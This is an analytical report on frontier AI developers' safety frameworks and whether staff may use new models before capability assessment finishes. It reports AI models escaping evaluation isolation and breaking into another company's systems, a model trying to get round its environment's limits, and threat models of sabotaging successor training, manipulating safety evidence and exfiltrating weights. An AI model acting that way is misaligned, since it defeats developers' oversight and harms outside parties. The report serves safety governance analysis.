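# Staff use of new frontier AI models before their capability assessment is finished

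## How a new model reaches staff before its assessment ends

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, on how they will keep those models from doing severe harm. A framework commits the company to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers, and to strengthen its protections when a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. California's SB 53 has since made publishing a framework a legal requirement, and New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

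A new model can do useful work before its testing ends. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says developers usually use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it publicly. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

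Developers' frameworks mostly permit staff to use a new model during its assessment, or do not mention such use. Their firmest conditions apply when a model is released outside the company or is found to have crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and staff use during the assessment happens before either event. Some developers have added a pre-access review, a short set of tests that a model must pass before staff or internal software agents can use it. Passing this review does not complete the assessment. OpenAI added one for its model GPT-6 Astra.

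Most of the evidence comes from three frameworks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the danger from its models as a whole, in which it also explains earlier decisions to put a new model into internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous ability and requires stronger safeguards for a model at the highest level, even during development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind. The trade site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the laboratory requires a formal safety review for large internal rollouts, as well as for releases, once a model reaches certain levels.

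### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

An assessment starts with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Many are sets of problems with known answers, while others measure how much the model helps a person. In one trial that Delaney and colleagues cite, Anthropic had some participants work on a virology protocol with a version of Mythos Preview, others with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and others with no AI. The differences between the groups' results give an estimate of how much the new model adds.

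The result of an assessment depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out everything a model can do. A model given one attempt and no tools may fail at a task it would manage with ten attempts and a search engine, and the developer would then underrate it. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations before October 2024 had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, though the company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

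The developer has to judge from these results whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds are described in words, and a test score alone seldom shows whether a model has reached one. For example, OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model at Critical, its top threshold for cyberattacks, can, given suitable tools, find previously unknown security holes and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if they had dramatically sped up AI progress.

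A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely once a model has the ability to contribute to it. Examples include filters that block requests about weapons, limits on the files and networks a model can reach, monitoring of its actions, and protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Interim safeguards are the limits and monitoring that a developer applies until it has finished the assessment and put in place the full protection the result requires.

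The assessment ends with the capability determination, the developer's formal decision on which thresholds the model has reached or on the risk it poses. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on a Risk Report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

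Alignment evaluations separately test what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or works around restrictions. A model can do well on them even if no one has measured its dangerous abilities.

### From pretraining to release

Development begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software or people grade the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Models learn to use tools and work on a problem for hours during this stage, so dangerous abilities can grow then too.

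During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, which evaluators can test long before training ends. The framework sets when they must test, and may base this on elapsed time or on effective compute, a measure of training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Some snapshots are "helpful-only", meaning that they lack the usual safety restrictions. Testers need these because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer, but the lack of refusals also makes these snapshots the most dangerous versions the developer has.

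OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes these stages in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model undergoes a safety review between stages. During research, it runs in an environment cut off from the internet, because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. In internal deployment, employees begin using it for ordinary work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI observes how it behaves before deciding on release. OpenAI considers this move from isolated research to ordinary use a large change in risk.

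Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the developer, by staff or automated tools, for work other than testing it. The pending period starts with internal deployment and ends with the capability determination. The model can change during this time. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often go through many short-lived variants, and that small changes can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the developer assessed. Employees may therefore be working with a version that no evaluator has fully tested, even if an earlier snapshot did well.

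The developer chooses a release candidate, the version it plans to release, and the evaluators test it. The developer may determine the model's capability level in steps. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that between those dates, some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the company's strictest security rules, while much other work with the model stayed on hold. Release comes last, usually with a system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results.

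### Four kinds of internal access

"Staff have access" can mean at least four things, and the risk differs a great deal between them.

Evaluators use the model to test it, normally in a closed environment. This testing is not internal deployment, and every framework depends on it. It can still cause harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got past their isolation and broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face.

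A small pilot group does real work with the model under close observation. The developer knows who the users are and can withdraw the model from all of them within the day.

When all staff have access, from researchers to accountants, they can use the model as a chat assistant or a coding tool. They use it for a wider range of tasks, and more people could misuse it.

Automated agents are programs in which the model itself reads files, runs commands, changes code and starts further jobs, often with an employee's permissions. At OpenAI, a model in internal deployment can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, model weights, security controls and the systems that run the safety evaluations.

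Suppose an engineer's machine has frozen because several searches are stuck. The engineer describes the problem to a model in a chat window, and the model proposes a command to fix it. The engineer reads the command, sees that it would also shut down every other program on the machine, and asks for a narrower one. If the model instead runs as an agent with access to the machine, it writes the same command and runs it. The model is equally capable in both cases, but nobody reads the agent's command before it takes effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case much like this one, in which the command did no damage because it timed out.

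The difference grows over a long session. An agent may take hundreds of steps that would each look acceptable to a reviewer and arrive at a result the reviewer would have refused. For this sort of reason, OpenAI had counted internal deployments of its frontier models among its highest-risk workloads, alongside its largest reinforcement learning runs. These deployments can combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

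### The case against early use, and the case for it

One danger is that an employee or contractor could use an unreleased model for a cyberattack or to work on a weapon, perhaps with a helpful-only version that refuses nothing. Acharya and Delaney note in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that such models may be well ahead of public ones in cybersecurity and biotechnology, which also makes them a target for theft by states and others. Until the assessment is finished, the developer does not know how much a malicious insider would gain. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it argued that its main biological and chemical scenarios involve large numbers of users with unguarded access, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model do not change the level of risk much. That argument is fair for weapons that many amateurs might attempt, but weaker for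 an ability that a single skilled person could use to great effect, such as finding unknown security holes.

The model may also do harm on its own initiative inside the company's systems. It might delete data, get around a restriction to finish a task or, in the worst case, try to copy its own weights outside the company. At an AI company, the systems an agent can reach can include the ones that produce the evidence about that agent. Anthropic says in its own policy that AI systems used heavily at major AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence that people use to assess their safety.

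Unassessed models could also manipulate how the company trains their successors, which is the most far-reaching danger. A model that writes training data, builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grades another model's answers helps shape the next model. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of this work could compound over time and be difficult to detect. Even without sabotage, an unwanted behavior such as gaming tests could pass from an unassessed model into the next one through the data, and the developer might find it in the old model only after training the new one.

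The first reason to give staff early access is the value of the work these models can do. The long-running OpenAI model whose faults the company described in July 2026 had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Developers want that kind of ability for their own research as soon as possible, and each week they wait may put them behind a competitor that doesn't. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hold back from public release the models that speed up AI research most. If a framework's firm conditions begin at release, they would never apply to models held back in this way.

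Safety work also needs new models. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments so that engineers can fix the weak points, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. When it tightened its rules in August 2026 and paused much of the work on Astra, it moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first. Researchers who want to know how a particular model misbehaves have to run that model, but none of this work requires giving it to the whole company.

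Real work also exposes faults that tests miss, and the evidence for this is more direct. During limited internal use, OpenAI's long-running model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured, including trying to get around the limits of its environment. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

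This is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, but it contains admissions that the company had little reason to invent. It weakens the case for making staff wait until testing ends, because the tests OpenAI had at the time would not have found these faults. However, it does not support opening a new model immediately to every agent in the company. OpenAI says it could find the problems and withdraw the model because the deployment was small and monitored.

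## When tests are triggered during training

A developer that tests for dangerous abilities only after training might find that its model has had them for months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three developers' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Pre-deployment tests have a clear deadline because the developer chooses the deployment date, but training has no equivalent date, so the safety policy has to include a rule for when to test.

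The early frameworks used two kinds of trigger. A compute trigger requires a test once the model in training exceeds the effective compute of the last model the developer assessed by a set amount. A time trigger requires a test after a set number of months. Anthropic and Google combined the two because a large pretraining run can make a model far more capable than its predecessor, and the developer can then keep improving it for months with little extra computation. These later improvements come from fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and from better prompts and tools.

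### Estimating effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On its own it is a poor guide to ability, because a better training method produces a more capable model with the same number of operations. Effective compute corrects for this. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement in a pretrained model's performance that would have come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K.

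To estimate K, a developer trains models of several sizes with one method and plots their performance against the compute used. The points usually lie close to a smooth curve, the scaling trend. The developer then measures the new model on the same material and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match its performance. Dividing that figure by the baseline model's compute gives K. Anthropic planned to track K during pretraining on a weighted mixture of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science.

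The calculation is sensitive to small errors. Performance in pretraining usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. If loss falls as a power of compute with exponent α, then K = (old loss ÷ new loss)^(1/α). If α is 0.05, for example, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by only 6.7 percent, and a 1 percent error in the measured loss shifts K by about 22 percent. A model with a measured K of 3.5 may therefore have already passed 4.

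Better algorithms can account for as much of the growth as more compute. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in its definition of the automated research threshold, in which three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". A rule that required testing after a fourfold increase in raw compute alone would not require a test of that model. But adjusting for algorithmic efficiency makes the result depend on which datasets the developer chooses and how it weights them, and a single number can hide the fact that a model has improved greatly at coding but barely at biology. In 2025, Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

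### The original intervals and what replaced them

| Developer | First interval | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months (2023) | Fourfold growth or six months (October 2024), then no set interval for tests (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Twofold growth in effective compute (2023) | Frequent cheap tests and rarer thorough ones (April 2025) |
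| Google | Sixfold growth in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Regular testing without a figure (February 2025) |

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the time limit and began treating a model that met either trigger as "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment, and therefore due for one itself. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time. Because each model was compared with the last one comprehensively assessed, a series of small improvements could add up to a trigger even if no single one was large.

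The February 2026 rewrite removed both triggers from the body of the policy, and Anthropic now mentions them only in its record of past changes. No change logged since then has restored them, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026. The three-to-six-month schedule for Risk Reports does not require Anthropic to test a model at any particular point in a training run, although it resembles the old interval. A run could begin and end between two reports.

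OpenAI issued its first framework as a beta version on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, at least once for every doubling of effective compute, OpenAI would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without its safety measures. This was the shortest of the three compute intervals, and OpenAI did not set a separate maximum number of months between tests.

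Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sorts tests by depth. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, OpenAI plans to run cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and, less often, rigorous "Deep Dives". This version remains in force while OpenAI prepares the revision it announced in August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers its legal obligations, adds that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. These are fixed amounts of computation above which a law applies to a model, so they would not determine how often a developer should test anyway.

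Google described its sixfold and three-month figures as an aim from the start. In its second version, it committed to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and also to look at any model that might show an exceptional jump over earlier ones.

As of December 2026, none of the three original compute intervals appears to still be in use, and neither does a fixed number of months between tests. Under their own frameworks, developers now mostly use their own judgment about when to test, though the European Union separately asks them, in its code of practice, to define assessment points during development.

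### A model that finishes between two tests

The old rules still illustrate how much a schedule of tests can establish. Suppose the last model a developer assessed was trained with 1 unit of effective compute, and a new training run ends at 10.

Under a fourfold rule, the developer tests the model when it reaches 4. The next test would be due at 16, but the run ends at 10, so the finished model is at 2.5 times the level last tested. Under a twofold rule, the developer tests at 2, 4 and 8, and the finished model is at 1.25 times the last of these. Under a sixfold rule, the developer tests only at 6, and the finished model is at about 1.7 times that level.

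The sixfold rule leaves a smaller gap here than the fourfold rule only because the run happened to stop soon after a test. If the run had ended at 5, the sixfold rule would have required no test, and staff would have received a model five times beyond anything the developer had assessed. The fourfold and twofold rules would both have left a gap of 1.25. The interval therefore sets only the largest possible gap, which occurs when training ends just before the next test. The finished model would then be nearly two times beyond the last one tested under OpenAI's old rule, nearly four times under Anthropic's and nearly six times under Google's. A time trigger can shorten the gap if the time limit is reached during training.

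If the developer has followed a fourfold rule, an employee who opens the new model on the day training ends knows that someone tested a version with more than a quarter of its effective compute. That test offers some reassurance if the tested version fell far short of every threshold and abilities grow smoothly, but the model could still have crossed a threshold between an effective compute of 4 and 10. Evaluators may also still have been analyzing the snapshot from 4 when the model reached 10, because the rule sets only when a test is due.

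The employee also learns nothing from the schedule about how good the tests were. A careful test at 4 may say more about the finished model than a hurried one at 8. And whatever reinforcement learning the model went through after pretraining lies outside the calculation altogether. A schedule limits how stale the evidence about a finished snapshot can be, but only a test of that snapshot can show what it can do. (Whether an overdue test prevents staff from using the model is a separate matter, which depends on the wording of each framework.)

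### The safety buffer

Developers saw from the beginning that a model might cross a threshold between two tests. They therefore built in a safety buffer by setting the tests to trigger while a model is still some distance below the threshold.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set the buffer between the alarm and the threshold at six times effective compute, and required a test each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that only just avoided the alarm at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5, which left room for training to continue while evaluators worked. With a buffer of three, the same model could cross the threshold before the next test.

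To set the warning threshold correctly, a developer has to predict which test score today implies a dangerous ability after a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this sixfold buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

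The new policy dropped the figure of six and instead required evaluators to forecast informally how further training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round. If a model fell just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could still shorten the interval by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This makes sense because a developer that cannot measure its margin can at least take smaller steps as its model approaches the threshold, but evaluators still have to recognize that the model is close.

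The argument from smooth growth has become harder to rely on. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned behavior the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Rough predictions work tolerably well when change is gradual, but they fail when it is sudden, which is when a buffer would matter most.

### Three days late, and the case for a longer interval

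The same 2024 review showed that Anthropic had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The company said that its teams had used the extra days to refine their elicitation and that this had improved the evaluations. It also found the policy's definition of the interval ambiguous. It clarified the definition and extended the limit to six months so that teams would not have to rush.

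A three-day lapse hardly matters for safety and would not by itself justify doubling the interval. Anthropic's better argument, given in its record of policy changes, was that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Some of the company's evaluations in that period had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and a weak test that a model appears to pass safely may be worse than a late one, because people will act on its result.

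The objection to a longer interval is that a model goes untested over a wider range. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the framework's first version, raises this objection about compute intervals. It cites research by Olsson and colleagues in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It concludes that a model's risk profile could change over a threefold increase or less. On that view, Anthropic's fourfold interval was potentially unsafe, and OpenAI's twofold interval was wiser if the company could keep to it.

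The arithmetic supports part of this. A change that occurs over a threefold increase in compute can fall entirely between two tests spaced fourfold apart, but not between tests spaced twofold apart. A fivefold change would always contain at least one test under the fourfold rule, but might contain none under Google's sixfold rule. However, the move from fivefold to threefold is conjecture, and in-context learning is a general skill that is harmless in itself. The example shows that abilities can emerge within a narrow range of compute, but not how narrow that range would be for a dangerous ability.

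A longer interval in months has the same effect on fine-tuning. At a steady pace of improvement, twice as much progress goes untested in six months as in three, and that amount grows each year if development speeds up. Anthropic was probably right that its evaluators needed more time for thorough work, but it could have kept a quick check every three months and done the thorough assessment every six. OpenAI later made a roughly similar split between quick and rigorous tests.

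### Testing during reinforcement learning

Compute works best as a trigger for tests in pretraining, where performance follows a known curve. It works less well in reinforcement learning, where a stage that uses much less compute than pretraining can add a great deal of ability. There is no agreed way to place such gains on the scaling trend. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2025 and counted fine-tuning and better elicitation in calendar months because it had no metric that would estimate their effect more precisely.

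Elapsed time is a crude measure of how much further training a model has had. A time trigger treats two models alike if each has had six more months of training, even if one went through a few small experiments and the other through the largest reinforcement learning run its developer has ever attempted.

When a developer takes snapshots frequently, effective compute barely changes from one to the next, so a rule that compared neighboring snapshots would never require a test. Comparing each snapshot with the last fully assessed model solves that problem in principle, but only if the developer has a measure of effective compute that covers reinforcement learning.

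Developers have partly turned to quick tests that measure ability directly and show when a thorough test is needed. One example is Anthropic's preliminary assessment, in force from October 2024 until the rewrite. Evaluators used automated tests in risky domains to check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through the full process. The policy required further testing only if it was. Evaluators then had to map the ways someone might use the model to cause harm, test versions without safety training, and allow for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

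Using quick tests to decide when to run thorough ones saves effort, but if a quick test underrates a model, nobody runs the thorough test that would have exposed the mistake. OpenAI takes some account of this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company regards any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A low score on a quick test is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for a model whose new skills appear only over long sessions.

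An early-warning test checks for an easier ability that a model would need before it could have the dangerous one. For automated AI research, Anthropic used software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that could not do a wide range of these on its own could not replace a researcher, so the company treated failure as enough to rule out its research thresholds. If a model succeeded, Anthropic had to begin testing for the thresholds themselves and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place. Google builds the safety buffer into its early-warning evaluations by setting an alert level meant to show that a model may reach a threshold before the next round of tests.

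These tests give useful warning while models still fail them. Once a model passes, the developer knows that the threshold may be near but no longer has its simplest way of showing that the model is below it. Anthropic had this problem with automated research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

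Anthropic had already adopted a trigger that avoids some of these problems. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report on every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Comparing a new model with an earlier one captures improvements from any source, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and better tools. Similarly, the current policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has already analyzed publicly.

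Anthropic's 2025 policy used a number for a comparison of this sort. If a model required stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another with equal or greater effective compute. It would monitor the new model's abilities during pretraining and pause if they matched the earlier model's. "Significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold. The developer has to test a model to some extent before making the comparison, and then decides whether the difference is large enough. This is more flexible than a fourfold rule, but much harder for an outsider to check.

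OpenAI has begun to set conditions on training runs themselves. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

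Such a condition has an advantage over an interval because it requires the developer to gather evidence before the model gains new abilities. But that evidence comes from smaller runs or earlier snapshots, and the large run is meant to produce a more capable model, so the developer still has to test the final model when the run ends.

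## Whether the framework texts bar staff use while the result is pending

None of the three main frameworks bars all internal use of a new model until its capability assessment is finished. OpenAI's comes closest, but its rule clearly covers only some systems, and it requires a set of tests before use rather than a finished capability determination.

Whether a framework bars staff use while the result is pending depends on whether "deployment" includes use inside the company and whether the developer must finish an assessment before that use starts. It also depends on whether a condition applies only once the developer has found or forecast that the model crosses a threshold, and on who can make an exception. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed its policy on some of these points, so version 2.2, from May 2025, has to be considered separately from the current version 3.4. OpenAI's framework is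 still version 2. Google's is version 3.1, from April 2026, the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in July 2026.

### What counts as deployment

A rule that a developer must test a model "before deployment" makes staff wait for the test before using the model only if "deployment" includes internal use as well as release to outsiders.

Google defines deployment most clearly. An external deployment is a release to anyone outside Google, and an internal deployment is a release restricted to Google employees for internal use. In "high-risk internal deployments", employees use the model for work that could enable a severe threat scenario. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research. The high-risk category would include a researcher whose agents design and run training experiments, but not an accountant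 who asks the model about a spreadsheet.

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would extend its safety reviews to internal use, it described them as covering "large-scale internal deployments". The newer wording goes by purpose instead of size, which matters in some cases. A chat assistant for every employee is a large deployment but not an especially dangerous one. Five researchers with many agents might speed up AI development a great deal, and the newer wording covers them. However, someone at Google has to judge which uses are high-risk, and an outsider would find that judgment harder to check than a count of users.

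OpenAI does not define "deployment". Some clauses of its framework refer to external or internal deployment, and others just to deployment. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. One of its examples is a much more capable agentic system, "including significant agents deployed only internally", so internal use counts as deployment at least some of the time. OpenAI's separate framework for its legal obligations uses the word more narrowly, listing use and deployment separately when it describes risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models.

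Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied its deployment standard to both customers and the company's own users. Version 3.4 distinguishes "publicly deployed" from "internally deployed" models, so internal use still counts as deployment. But it does not define when internal deployment begins, so it is unclear whether a model that ten engineers try for an afternoon would qualify. OpenAI draws the line at the point where a model leaves the isolated research environment, which is easier to apply.

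### Whether an assessment has to come first

Google conducts a critical capability assessment, its full check of a model against its thresholds, "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. Its framework has no matching rule for the first internal deployment. Google also runs a quicker comparison with the last assessed version to decide whether a new version needs a full assessment. This comparison typically happens at the end of a round of training after pretraining. That may well be before staff receive the model, but the framework does not require that order.

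OpenAI's rule is that "prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations", which are automated tests. OpenAI compiles the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group. An agent that will never leave the company is deployed only internally, so OpenAI has to test it before staff use it. A model that OpenAI plans to release is deployed twice, first to staff and then to the public. Under the most lenient reading of the rule, OpenAI would only have to test it before the public deployment.

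The lenient reading has an odd result if OpenAI intends to keep one agent internal and release another, equally capable one in two months. Staff use both in the same way in the meantime, but only the first must be tested before they start. A stricter reading is possible because OpenAI's list of covered deployments only gives examples, so opening a model to staff could itself count as a "new deployment". The Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether a model is covered, but the framework contains no instruction to prefer the stricter reading.

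Even under the strict reading, staff must wait only for tests, not for the determination. After reading the Capabilities Report, the Safety Advisory Group may ask for a Deep Dive, which can include expert testing or laboratory studies. The framework does not specify whether an internal deployment must stay on hold during the Deep Dive.

OpenAI now conducts a safety review before internal deployment, although its Preparedness Framework does not generally require one between research and staff use. The requirement comes from OpenAI's November 2026 document. 日本時事新聞 reports that the review covers the safeguards as well as the model, and includes tests of alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor the model.

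The triggers for assessment in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework did not depend on when staff got access to a model. Version 3.4 has no clause requiring internal use to wait, and its reporting rules imply that use can come first. Anthropic includes an internal model in a Risk Report if it has already deployed the model and "determined" that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. If Anthropic made the deployment decision between two reports, it reviews that decision afterwards.

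The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". This suggests that some assessment exists by the time of the decision. But the policy does not specify which decisions are relevant or how complete the assessment must be, so a preliminary memo might be enough.

The Risk Reports indirectly create a more definite commitment. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process". When a Risk Report describes a measure against risk, the policy requires the company to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. If the review counts as such a measure, Anthropic could still skip it for one model but would normally have to disclose this in a later report. The company could also change the review without amending the policy.

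Other developers that METR lists as having published safety policies include Meta, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. These policies typically plan tests before deployment, and it is again unclear whether staff use counts as deployment. Meta's February 2025 framework went further in one respect, limiting access to a core research team once a model reached High risk and to a small number of experts once it reached Critical. Both limits took effect only after a finding about the model's risk. No developer appears to have published a rule that bars all staff from using a new model until its capability determination is complete.

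### Conditions that begin at a threshold

The conditions on internal use become firmer once a developer finds that a model crosses a threshold, but they depend on the kind of danger. For a model at its High level for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI requires tighter security around the model, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment. It has no specific safeguard for staff use. For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that the model causes on its own initiative, for "large-scale internal deployment", because a model that is good at hacking might get past the isolation and monitoring OpenAI uses to control every other risk.

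OpenAI does not define "large-scale". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also leaves the clause's meaning uncertain, adding "probably" after this requirement in its summary. The clause also conflicts with the framework's general rule that all systems that reach High must have sufficient safeguards "before they are deployed". That wording might require staff to wait for safeguards against biological misuse as well. The more specific table of requirements suggests they would not have to, and a company would most likely follow the table.

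OpenAI's framework requires only security controls when a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement. It places no further conditions on how OpenAI's researchers use the model. This is surprising because OpenAI defines the level by the model's effect on those researchers, so the danger arises mainly through internal use.

OpenAI treats the Critical threshold differently, requiring additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" it. The heading of the section containing this requirement refers to safeguards before internal use. This is the clearest case in the three frameworks of a condition that a forecast can trigger. For each Critical threshold, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

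OpenAI imposed its strictest security rules on Astra before it had a firm finding. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it placed Astra at that level while the 2025 version was still in force and set out the safeguards in a separate announcement.

Google exempts staff use from part of its requirements even when a model is above a threshold. For misuse, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, deployment mitigations are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". If Google found that a model could greatly help someone carry out a cyberattack, its employees could keep using it without those mitigations. Google would still have to protect the model's weights to a level it considered adequate.

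Google's rules for machine learning research and misalignment are stricter. Once a model reaches one of these thresholds, a high-risk internal deployment can begin only after the "appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. At the more serious thresholds, Google also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A risk assessment is enough at a lower threshold, which covers models that can understand their situation and evade oversight well enough that they might undermine human control. Ordinary internal use does not need this approval at either level.

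In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not yet provide. This commitment, which applied until the safeguards were in place, allowed a temporary restriction on staff use but did not automatically require one.

Version 3.4 is stricter in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks a developer at the threshold for automated research should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require internal controls strong enough to restrain the chief executive. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. Its plan for the same threshold is to log and analyze all critical development work,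 test alignment, improve security and publish Risk Reports.

| Outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use must wait for an assessment | No such rule in 2.2 or 3.4 | Quick tests for significant, much more capable agents that stay internal | No such rule |
| Use must wait only above a threshold | Version 2.2, in part: reduce interim risk if required safeguards are not ready | Large-scale use at High for cybersecurity; any use at Critical, including when forecast | High-risk use at the research and misalignment thresholds |
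| No rule that use must wait | Version 3.4, all internal use | Most staff use of a model planned for release, on the lenient reading | Ordinary internal use, and high-risk use before a threshold finding |

### Who can make an exception

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions. OpenAI states that its leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

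Google gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a committee or an office. That body can also let a small group of trusted outside testers use a model before its critical capability assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, welcomes the new thresholds and the higher security standard. But it calls the governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This criticism applies especially to internal use, since no customer or outside tester would be there to notice if Google classified a risky use as an ordinary one.

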